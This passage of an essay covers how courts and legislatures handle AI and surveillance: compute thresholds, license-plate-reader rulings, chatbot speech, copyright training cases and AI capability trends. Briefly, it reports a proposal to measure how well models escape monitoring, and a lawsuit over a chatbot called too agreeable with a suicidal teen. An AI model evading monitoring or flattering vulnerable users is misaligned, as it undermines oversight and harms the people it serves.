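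Measuring a model's abilities reliably is harder. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a company would learn that the law applied to it only after paying to build the model. Tests also become less useful over time. The evaluation group METR reported in November that models' abilities in AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). California has started to address who does the testing. In September 2026 its governor signed a law for certifying independent organizations to review models, according to *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026).

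In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits on themselves using pretraining loss, an exact score for how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan's reply included data on three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. Their loss therefore reflected almost none of the improvement. Kaplan also worried that a limit on loss alone would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can make a model harder to align. He proposed combining tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI.

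Revenue is the least technical measure and in some ways the most reliable. Companies already calculate it, auditors check it, and better algorithms don't make it obsolete. California and New York use the previous year's revenue and include affiliates, so a rich company can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But revenue mostly shows which companies can afford the paperwork. A startup that has raised billions but has nothing to sell yet could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations, and California wouldn't require a safety framework from it. The legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that it might then need another law.

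## AI in the courts so far

Legislators in California and New York could set a threshold for training compute and revisit it later, but judges have to decide the disputes that reach them, usually under rules older than the technology. The main AI rulings so far concern police cameras that read license plates, a chatbot that a mother blamed for her son's suicide, and companies that copied books and other texts to train their software.

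### Cameras that read license plates

A license-plate reader photographs passing cars from a pole or a police vehicle. Software reads each plate and stores it with the time and place, so an officer can look up a plate and see where the car has been. Without the software, somebody would have to look through the photographs one by one. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, also records a car's make, color and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers, so police can search for a car without knowing its plate. The commentator Richard Hanania says there are about 120,000 Flock cameras in the United States.

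Nearly every court that has considered these systems has found that no search occurred. The most detailed explanation is in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), in which two residents challenged the Virginia city's 176 Flock cameras. Judge Mark Davis let the suit proceed in early 2025 because the claim of dragnet surveillance was plausible, but he ruled for the city after both sides had gathered evidence.

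The cameras stood in 75 clusters along more than 1,700 miles of road, or about one cluster for every 23 miles. Police kept the images for 21 days, down from 30 before a state law took effect in July 2025. Over four and a half months, the cameras photographed the two residents' cars about 475 and 325 times, and both cars were among the 5 percent they photographed most often.

Davis compared these figures with the phone records in *Carpenter*. The system caught each plaintiff's full plate two or three times a day on average, while the phone company had logged about 101 locations a day. He thought no fixed number could mark the limit, but he found a difference of 30 to 50 times enough to decide the case. The photographs were also typically taken miles apart, at intervals of 45 to 50 minutes, so they did not consistently show where a trip began or ended. Davis accepted that plate readers could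 become too intrusive at some point, but his answer for Norfolk was "not today". In a footnote, he said that a case about a city with a reader at one street corner after another might follow the concurring opinions in *Jones*.

Few constitutional rulings tie protection so directly to what a technology can do. Under Davis's approach, each new camera brings the city closer to conducting a search. If captures rose in proportion to cameras, Norfolk would need roughly 6,000 to 9,000 cameras before the plaintiffs' cars produced as many records a day as Carpenter's phone, though Davis did not set that as the threshold.

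Three months earlier, the Court of Appeals of Virginia (2025) had reached the same result about the same network, which then had 172 cameras and a 30-day limit. The court reversed a trial judge who had required a warrant. Flock Safety said in its announcement *Flock Applauds Virginia Court of Appeals Ruling Affirming Constitutionality of LPR Cameras* (2025) that the ruling removed "the only adverse decision in the country".

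The Fifth Circuit had an easier case in *United States v. Porter* (2026). Gautier, Mississippi, had no more than ten license plate readers. One of them alerted an officer to a car linked to a man wanted for aggravated assault, and the officer found a Glock with a machine-gun switch under the seat. The judges compared the readers to the beeper in *Knotts*. They pointed out that the car had set off alerts earlier that day and the day before, but the officer had failed to find it in traffic.

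Some judges who ruled for the police were uneasy. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), a robbery case, an Ohio judge admitted the plate-reader evidence but called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question". He saw "a qualitative leap forward" from most earlier plate-reader cases, some of which had involved only a few images, according to *N.D.Ohio*, an excerpt on a legal blog.

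### Plate readers after Chatrie

All of those rulings came before *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court held that obtaining even two hours of phone-location records is a search. A federal trial court in California was the first to consider plate readers afterward, in *United States v. Riley* (unrelated to the earlier cases of that name). Detectives investigating two kidnappings had searched two cities' Flock databases and obtained four photographs of the defendant's car from each. In September 2026, Judge Virginia Phillips ruled that this was not a Fourth Amendment search, because eight photographs could not produce the "all-encompassing record" that had worried the Supreme Court. Kerr quotes her reasoning in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), and expects *Chatrie* to make other courts rethink the issue.

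On October 1 a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that a warrantless search of Flock's license plate records was unconstitutional (Constantin, 2026, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*). A Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, had looked up a Mazda SUV because it had California plates. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the required reasons, although he had seen no violation. Flock returned more than 50 records of the car's movements in several states over a month, including a short trip to the California-Arizona border. Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely, held her until a police dog arrived, and arrested her after officers searched the car. Prosecutors charged her with possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute.

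In *United States v. Kyle* (2026), Judge Sara Hill relied on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* to hold that the database query was a search. She reasoned that people expect a friend to mention having seen them drive past a store last week, but don't expect a stranger to hand them a log of everywhere their car has been for 30 days, with photographs, and share it with police across the country (Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026)). Hill also found that Alaniz had held Kyle too long after the traffic stop, so an appeals court could uphold the result without ruling on the cameras.

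Three other federal courts in Oklahoma had ruled the opposite way, and the day after Hill's ruling a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's plate readers. In November, in a case about transporting a minor for sex, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. He described Flock's records as snapshots and wrote that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities" (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

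| Ruling | Camera network | Records at issue | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeals of Virginia, October 2025 | 172 cameras, 30 days of data | Pictures of one driver's car | No |
| *Schmidt*, January 2026 | 176 cameras, 21 days of data | 2 to 3 captures a day of each plaintiff's car | No |
| *Porter*, 2026 | About 10 cameras | One alert, with a few earlier ones | No |
| *Riley*, September 2026 | Two cities' cameras | Four photographs from each city | No |
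| *Kyle*, October 2026 | Cameras in several states | More than 50 records over a month | Yes |

The number of records can't explain this pattern, because Kyle's car produced fewer than two a day, slightly below the rate for the Norfolk plaintiffs' cars. Davis examined one city's cameras and residents whose plates no officer had ever looked up, whereas Hill examined a multistate query about a driver whom nobody had reason to suspect.

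The judges also disagree about whether to plan for better technology. Davis and Lewis considered only the system as it stood, while Hill warned that plate readers were coming to resemble a fleet of drones over a city. In the thermal-imager case, Scalia looked ahead as Hill did and wrote a rule that covered devices still in development.

Kerr thinks judges will end up treating the use of plate readers either as always a search or, on public roads, as never one. Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* reproduces a lecture in which he argued that either position is coherent. A rule based on the number of cameras would encourage police to stay just under the limit, and a rule against combining data from different cameras would be hard to apply. *Chatrie* makes a compromise harder. If its refusal to set a minimum carried over to cars, a single photograph of a plate would be a search,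 and few judges will accept that. But once they allow one photograph, they have to set a limit or let the police take as many as they like.

Some other kinds of data already get protection close to Kerr's first extreme. According to Court Watch's *Judge rules tower dumps search inherently unconstitutional*, a magistrate refused the FBI four warrants for tower dumps, and Judge Reeves of Mississippi then ruled that such searches are inherently unconstitutional.

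Matthew Tokson, who studied the lower courts' response to *Carpenter*, takes the recent plate-reader cases as a sign that the systems are unconstitutional in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026). He also reports that more than 80 cities have canceled or declined to renew contracts, which is clearer evidence of political change than of legal change. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) describes the court challenges as almost uniformly unsuccessful.

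The appeals courts may change that. *Schmidt* is before the Fourth Circuit, which must consider a Supreme Court decision that Davis did not have (WV MetroNews, *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit heard another plate-reader argument this fall. In September, the Seventh was about to take up Illinois's cameras, according to Bilyk's *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate* (2026). In July, the Eleventh heard an appeal from one of Lewis's earlier rulings, and the State of Georgia (2026) and 15 other states filed a brief supporting the government.

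### If one officer may look

The best case for plate readers is that they speed up what police may already do. States require plates to be visible so that officers can read them, and nobody disputes that an officer on a corner may note every plate that passes and look any of them up. A commenter on Hanania's post reasoned that if police may do this, "surely they also have the right to do it efficiently", and asked where any limit on efficiency would stop. Radios, fingerprint files and computerized warrant checks all made lawful police work faster without turning it into a search. A court that objects only to a camera's speed has to explain why those tools were acceptable and why a hundred officers with notebooks could lawfully compile the same record.

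Proponents of license plate cameras say that reading every plate leaves less room for an officer's bias than ordinary traffic stops do. A study by Flock estimated that its cameras help solve 700,000 crimes a year, about a tenth of all reported crime, but it relied on answers from 123 police agencies that were Flock customers.

In *The Digital Panopticon*, a Cato Institute essay, Fox (2026) answers that the Constitution was designed to make government less efficient in order to protect liberty. That argument is too broad, because it would count equally against the computerized warrant check. Kagan's point about Google's records is a narrower reply that also applies to plate readers. An officer who becomes curious about a driver in October can use the stored records to retrace her movements in September, which an officer standing on a street corner could not do.

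This efficiency argument seems right about an alert that a wanted man's car has just passed, as in *Porter*, because such an alert is an efficient version of the old lookout notice. It is much weaker for Alaniz's query, which gave him a month of someone's travels before he had any reason to suspect her. A court could distinguish live alerts from stored histories without counting cameras. It would still have to decide whether a history of one day, or one photograph, is enough.

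Disputes over face recognition have tended to concern accuracy rather than privacy. Fox describes Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who spent more than five months in jail after face-recognition software linked her to a crime in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant information about the software that had picked him out, including its error rates, so that he could challenge its reliability. A perfectly accurate system would resolve that concern about reliability but increase the concern about privacy, since it could track people on foot, which plate readers can't.

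Searchable video raises the same difficulty. When the Seventh Circuit allowed 18 months of footage from cameras outside a house, an investigator had to watch or skim it. Software that can find every visit by one person in a few seconds makes the same footage far more revealing. A judge could take that into account by following Davis, but not by asking only what passers-by could see.

Most courts have therefore extended the *Knotts* rule for travel on public roads to networks of cameras, though several have warned that they may reconsider. Hill instead extended the treatment of private location history in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. No court has created a new legal category for camera networks.

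### Whether chatbot output is speech

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with AI characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was speech that users had a First Amendment right to receive.

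In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The company had compared its product to video games and other media that the Constitution protects. Conway reasoned that courts protect games because they communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together do the same. She drew on Justice Barrett's doubts about whether AI moderation expresses anyone's views.

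Conway put off deciding whether chatbot output is protected, and left room for the company to make a better argument later. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had reviewed her ruling. Her reasoning depended on whether there was human expression behind the words, not on how capable the model was, and a model that writes ten times better doesn't necessarily have more human expression behind its output.

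The company's better argument was probably the one based on listeners' rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive Communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights. By the same reasoning, a person who asks a chatbot about abortion or the war in Ukraine has an interest in reading the answer, regardless of who or what composed it. If that answer had no protection, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor.

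Free-speech protection for the output would not necessarily have ended Garcia's case. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defense. If a person can be liable for such words, a company might be liable for similar words from its product.

Other courts have decided AI cases without settling the point. Two days before Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a case in which ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The judge applied ordinary defamation law, asking whether a reasonable reader would have believed the claim after OpenAI's warnings about errors, and whether the company had been at fault. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election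 videos, in a suit by a man who had used an AI-generated voice to parody Kamala Harris. That case was easier because a person had made the video and chosen to post it.

Product liability law may also let judges avoid deciding whether a chatbot's words are speech, if they accept the distinction Conway drew. She allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, made similar design claims against OpenAI that August.

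The distinction is easy to apply to age checks but much harder to apply to a complaint that the chatbot was too agreeable, because a chatbot is agreeable mainly in what it says. A court that ordered the company to fix this defect would be telling it to change the content of the chatbot's answers.

### Training on copyrighted books

In copyright, AI companies make an argument like the efficiency argument about plate readers when they compare training a model to a person learning by reading. In June 2025, two judges on the same federal court in California responded to that comparison in opposite ways, two days apart.

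Copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. The company had bought and scanned millions of printed books, and had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, but they argued that it would produce works that competed with theirs. Alsup replied that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren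 to write well would cause "an explosion of competing works", and that copyright law did not protect authors from that kind of competition.

He held that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was a separate use and was not fair use. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The authors therefore had no reason to appeal the ruling on learning.

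Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), but he rejected Alsup's comparison. He reasoned that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. A model could "flood the market" and reduce sales of books by human authors, even if no output copies any of them. Chhabria expected this to hurt typical romance and spy novels more than books by famous writers.

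Meta won because the thirteen authors suing it "made the wrong arguments" and offered no real evidence that AI-generated books would flood the market. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that his ruling affected only those thirteen people.

Chhabria is concerned with how much AI can write, because a single human reader can't write enough to depress the price of a whole genre. Fair use law had always counted harm to the market, but earlier courts had little reason to worry about harm from books that copied nothing. In Chhabria's account, the scale of the technology turned that harm from a minor consideration into what may be the decisive one. Neither judge's conclusion rests on the difference in reading speed, though a person who read one book a day would need about 19,000 years to finish seven million.

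The strongest objection to Chhabria's theory is that copyright forbids copying, not competition. A novelist who learns the craft by reading thrillers owes their authors nothing, even if her own books outsell theirs. Chhabria answers that Meta copied the books in full to build the competing product, so a court has to ask how that copying affects their market. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the legality of training depend on what happens afterward. A company copies the books before it knows how well its model will write, and the better the model turns out, the weaker the company's defense becomes. Under Alsup's approach, improvement makes no difference as long as the model doesn't reproduce the books.

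Both judges used the old category of fair use. Alsup kept it almost unchanged by treating the model like a reader. Chhabria gave the market factor a new meaning, which comes closer to making new law, although he lacked the evidence to apply it.

### The ROSS case

The first AI training case to reach an appeals court involved an older, non-generative kind of AI. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. It trained the software on material that a contractor had prepared from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Judge Bibas, who later wrote the Third Circuit's machine-gun opinion, was the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. In February 2025 he held that ROSS's copying was not fair use, mainly because ROSS had used the headnotes to build a substitute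 for Westlaw. He added that "only non-generative AI is before me today".

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit also ruled against ROSS on fair use and distinguished its tool from generative AI, the Rio Times reports. ROSS's software answered lawyers' questions by finding existing judicial opinions, as Westlaw does, whereas a language model writes new text and can do many things that the books in its training data cannot. This difference helps AI companies on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the copying. It may hurt them on the fourth, the effect on the market, because a language model can fill a market with new text and a search engine can't.

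The Third Circuit applied existing fair use law to ROSS and left generative AI for another case. Its ruling gives Thomson Reuters and other publishers a strong precedent against a direct competitor that trains on their work. It doesn't settle whether a court should treat a language model as a student, as Alsup did, or as a means of mass-producing competing books.

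## How long courts take, and whether AI allows the wait

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020, so the first appeals-court ruling on AI training took more than six years. ROSS had stopped operating by early 2021, and ChatGPT appeared while the case was still before the trial judge. Some scholars think courts are right to take their time over new technology, while others think the delay does damage. The speed of AI makes both arguments more important.

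### The case for waiting

Kerr argues that judges should usually wait before ruling on a new technology. To restore an old balance, a court has to know how far the technology has upset it, and early on both the equipment and people's habits are still changing. His main example is *Olmstead*, the 1928 wiretapping case. He suspects that the Court would have protected phone calls well before 1967 if it had not ruled while the telephone's role was still changing.

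The justices argued about this in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), which concerned a police officer's text messages on a pager issued by his employer. Justice Kennedy decided the case without saying whether the Fourth Amendment protects such messages, because he thought courts risk error if they rule on a technology before its role in society is clear. Justice Scalia called changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty". Kerr replies that Scalia had done something similar himself. Scalia's thermal-imager rule depended on the device not being in general public use, and within a decade thermometers with the same technology were on sale to the public for about $50.

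A court that doesn't want to wait can issue a ruling and admit that it is temporary. Kerr thinks this is worse than not ruling, because Congress is less likely to pass a law if it believes judges have already dealt with the problem, and because a wrong ruling is hard to overturn. Under *Davis v. United States* (2011), prosecutors can still use evidence that police gathered in reliance on binding precedent even if the defendant gets that precedent overturned, so defendants have little reason to challenge it.

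### What happens in the meantime

The technology scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty with this advice in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, people have built so much around it that it is hard to change. Police departments, for example, sign contracts, train officers and bring cases that depend on the new tool. Google was receiving thousands of geofence warrants a year before any appeals court had ruled on whether one was valid.

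The people searched during those years will probably get no remedy. Justice Alito pointed out in his *Chatrie* dissent that it would be nearly impossible to show that any officer who relied on this type of warrant acted in bad faith, since the Supreme Court had never given guidance on it. He meant this as a reason not to take the case, but it is also a good argument for ruling earlier, because officers can keep relying on these warrants in good faith until the courts rule.

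Waiting can also settle the legal question, because the public-use condition for thermal imagers and the common-use test for guns both depend on how widely people use the technology. By the time a court rules, sales may have determined the outcome. *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, distinguishes a permissive approach, which allows a technology until someone shows harm, from a precautionary one, which restrains it until someone shows that it is safe. A court that postpones a ruling usually takes the permissive approach in effect, even if it doesn't intend to.

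### From the robbery to the ruling

| Date | Event | Months since the robbery |
|---|---|---|
| May 20, 2019 | A man robs the credit union in Midlothian | 0 |
| June 14, 2019 | A magistrate issues the geofence warrant | 1 |
| March 2022 | The trial judge finds the warrant invalid but admits the evidence | 33 |
| July 2024 | A Fourth Circuit panel finds no search | 62 |
| April 2025 | The full Fourth Circuit splits seven to seven | 71 |
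| July 2025 | Google moves Location History onto users' devices | 74 |
| April 27, 2026 | The Supreme Court hears argument | 83 |
| June 29, 2026 | The Supreme Court finds a search | 85 |

The Supreme Court accounts for only the last 14 months of the wait. The Fourth Circuit took more than three years, and the full court's decision was a single sentence, with the judges explaining their disagreements in separate opinions.

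Google ended the practice by redesigning a product, eleven months before the justices ruled on it. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber had also received geofence warrants, but Google was the only company known to have answered them. Alito was right that the procedure was obsolete, but Google could make it usable again with another redesign.

The case is also awkward for Kerr's view that delay should give judges better facts. An appeals court works mostly from the trial record, and Justice Kagan said in a footnote that she was describing Location History as it worked in 2019. The justices ruled a decade after the first geofence warrant, on a system that no longer existed. This did little harm, because the majority's rule covers phone-location records in general and doesn't depend on how Google stores them.

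### Judges or legislators

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses separates four problems people may mean when they complain that law lags behind technology. A new harm may need a new law. It may be unclear which of an old law's categories a new thing belongs in, as with the bump stock. An old law may cover too much or too little, like an export limit that covers a desktop computer. Or an old law may no longer serve a purpose. A judge can resolve uncertainty by deciding a case. Judges can do much less about the other three problems, which mostly require new rules.

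Crootof and Ard write that a new technology raises doubts about whether a law applies, whether it still serves its purpose, and which institution should decide. Lawyers often skip the last question.

Alito has been consistent on this point. In the 2012 GPS case, he wrote that legislators are better placed to gauge public attitudes and draw detailed lines, and that he was applying the Fourth Amendment only because Congress and most states had not passed laws on GPS tracking. In *Carpenter*, he added that the Amendment restrains only the government, while some of the greatest threats to privacy may come from private companies, which statutes can regulate. In *Chatrie*, he cited a 2013 decision that upheld the collection of arrested people's DNA, partly because a state statute limited what officials could do with it.

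The best evidence for his view is the federal wiretap law of 1968. Under it, investigators need a judge's order, can wiretap only for listed crimes, and must show that ordinary methods have failed or would be too dangerous. An order lasts at most thirty days unless a judge renews it, and investigators must try not to listen to irrelevant calls. Courts have since spent far more time applying this statute than working out constitutional rules for wiretaps.

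But Congress passed the Wiretap Act six months after *Katz*. In another 1967 case, the Supreme Court had struck down New York's eavesdropping law and explained its flaws, which gave Congress something close to a drafting guide. This is hard to reconcile with Kerr's claim that court rulings keep Congress from legislating. The 1934 statute fits his claim better, since Congress acted because the Court had refused to.

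Congress has done less well since. Its 1986 law on stored email required a warrant for messages up to 180 days old but not for older ones. That made some sense when storage was expensive and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email of any age. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to fix the statute, but the Senate never passed the bill. Bills on location tracking, introduced from 2011 onward, also failed. In his 2005 reply to Kerr, *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*, Daniel Solove argued that Congress's privacy statutes were full of gaps that it was often slow to repair, and the two decades since have mostly supported him.

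State legislatures have moved faster than the courts. Montana required warrants for phone location data in 2013, five years before *Carpenter*, and Virginia shortened the time that plate-reader images can be stored while the suit against Norfolk was still pending. Alito has a good argument that legislatures would write better rules than courts, but those rules protect only people whose legislators write them.

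### How far AI moves during a lawsuit

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also attempted, and estimates how long a task takes people when a model has a 50% chance of finishing it. METR (2026) estimated that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and a later version of its chart showed it doubling every four months. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest update in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) later relayed a report that the length now doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

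Other researchers measure how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a threefold gain each year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a gain of about 60-fold, but it counts only the reduction in computing that later models need to match an ability other models have already reached.

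Over a seven-year case (84 months), a length that doubles every seven months doubles 12 times, growing by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096. A quantity that triples every year grows by a factor of 3^7, or 2,187.

| Measure | Rate | Growth in seven years | Months for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, 2019–2025 | Doubles every 7 months | 4,096 times | 23 |
| Task length, later chart | Doubles every 4 months | 2.1 million times | 13 |
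| Task length, newest report | Doubles every 3.6 months | 10.6 million times | 12 |
| Algorithms, low estimate | 3 times a year | 2,187 times | 25 |
| Algorithms, middle estimate | 6 times a year | 280,000 times | 15 |
| Algorithms, high estimate | 60 times a year | 2.8 trillion times | 7 |

The larger numbers are not credible, because the trends will have to slow at some point. At the newest rate, a model that can do a week's work today would in seven years be doing tasks that take one person about 211,000 years. If the operations needed for a training run fell 60-fold a year, a run that takes 10^26 operations today would, over the same period, shrink to something a phone chip could do in seconds. The last column is more useful, because it assumes the trends hold for only a year or two. Six of these estimates, made by quite different methods, put capability jumps seven to 25 months apart,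 while *Chatrie* took 85 months.

Even the shorter extrapolations are shaky because the rate itself keeps changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is now speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

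The longest tasks are also the hardest to measure. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks in the earlier version, and estimated the rest. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) notes that the 12-hour estimate for one model had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the best models would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that seemed much too low to her. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworks METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

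Some tenfold gains in the length of tasks AI can complete are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes or 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

The most serious doubt is whether any of this describes real work. METR's older tasks have answers that a computer can check, which suits the way companies train models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects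 of its own employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that projections based on METR's chart overstate the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI by a factor of 33, but that is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at the newest rate. His other claim, that OpenAI's own figure grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October, would matter more if it held up, but it covers only four months.

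A seven-year case about AI would probably span several jumps in capability. How much that matters depends on the legal test. The answer to Judge Conway's question about chatbot speech doesn't depend on how good the model is, but the answer to Judge Chhabria's question about flooding the market could change by the time an appeals court reads the evidence.

Kerr's advice assumes that a technology eventually settles, and AI may not settle soon. If it doesn't, his second-best option, an explicitly temporary ruling, looks better than it did in 2011. In his defense, people's habits can settle while AI keeps improving, and privacy law depends heavily on habits.

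### Quicker ways to act

A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which blocks a practice while the lawsuit continues, if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. ABC got one about three months after it sued the FCC. But a person accused of a crime usually learns about a search only after it has happened, when an injunction can no longer stop it. Even a civil suit can be too slow. Baltimore's surveillance planes made their last flight in October 2020, almost eight months before the Fourth Circuit ruled against the program. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025, an injunction from a federal judge generally protects only the people who sued, unless they sue as a class.

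Agencies can move faster than Congress. ATF banned bump stocks about fifteen months after the Las Vegas shooting, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Cargill* in June 2024. Two weeks later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. An agency that stretches an old law to cover a new technology is now more likely to lose in court.

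Legislators can also give a statute an expiry date, so that they have to reconsider it. Congress did this with many of the surveillance powers it granted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and renewed them several times with modest changes. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, some of those powers lapsed for a day, and Congress replaced the bulk collection with a narrower program. The deadline forced a vote that might otherwise never have happened. An expiry date can also end a law whose supporters have lost their majority, as happened to the federal assault-weapons ban in 2004.

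Letting officials change a number is quicker still, as the computer export limits showed. Where only a legislature can change the number, as with California's compute threshold, a two-year expiry date would suit the rates in the table, since AI would have time for roughly one or two capability jumps before the number lapsed. Both approaches work only for questions that can be settled with a number. Courts will still have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, at their usual pace and on evidence about whichever model the plaintiff used.
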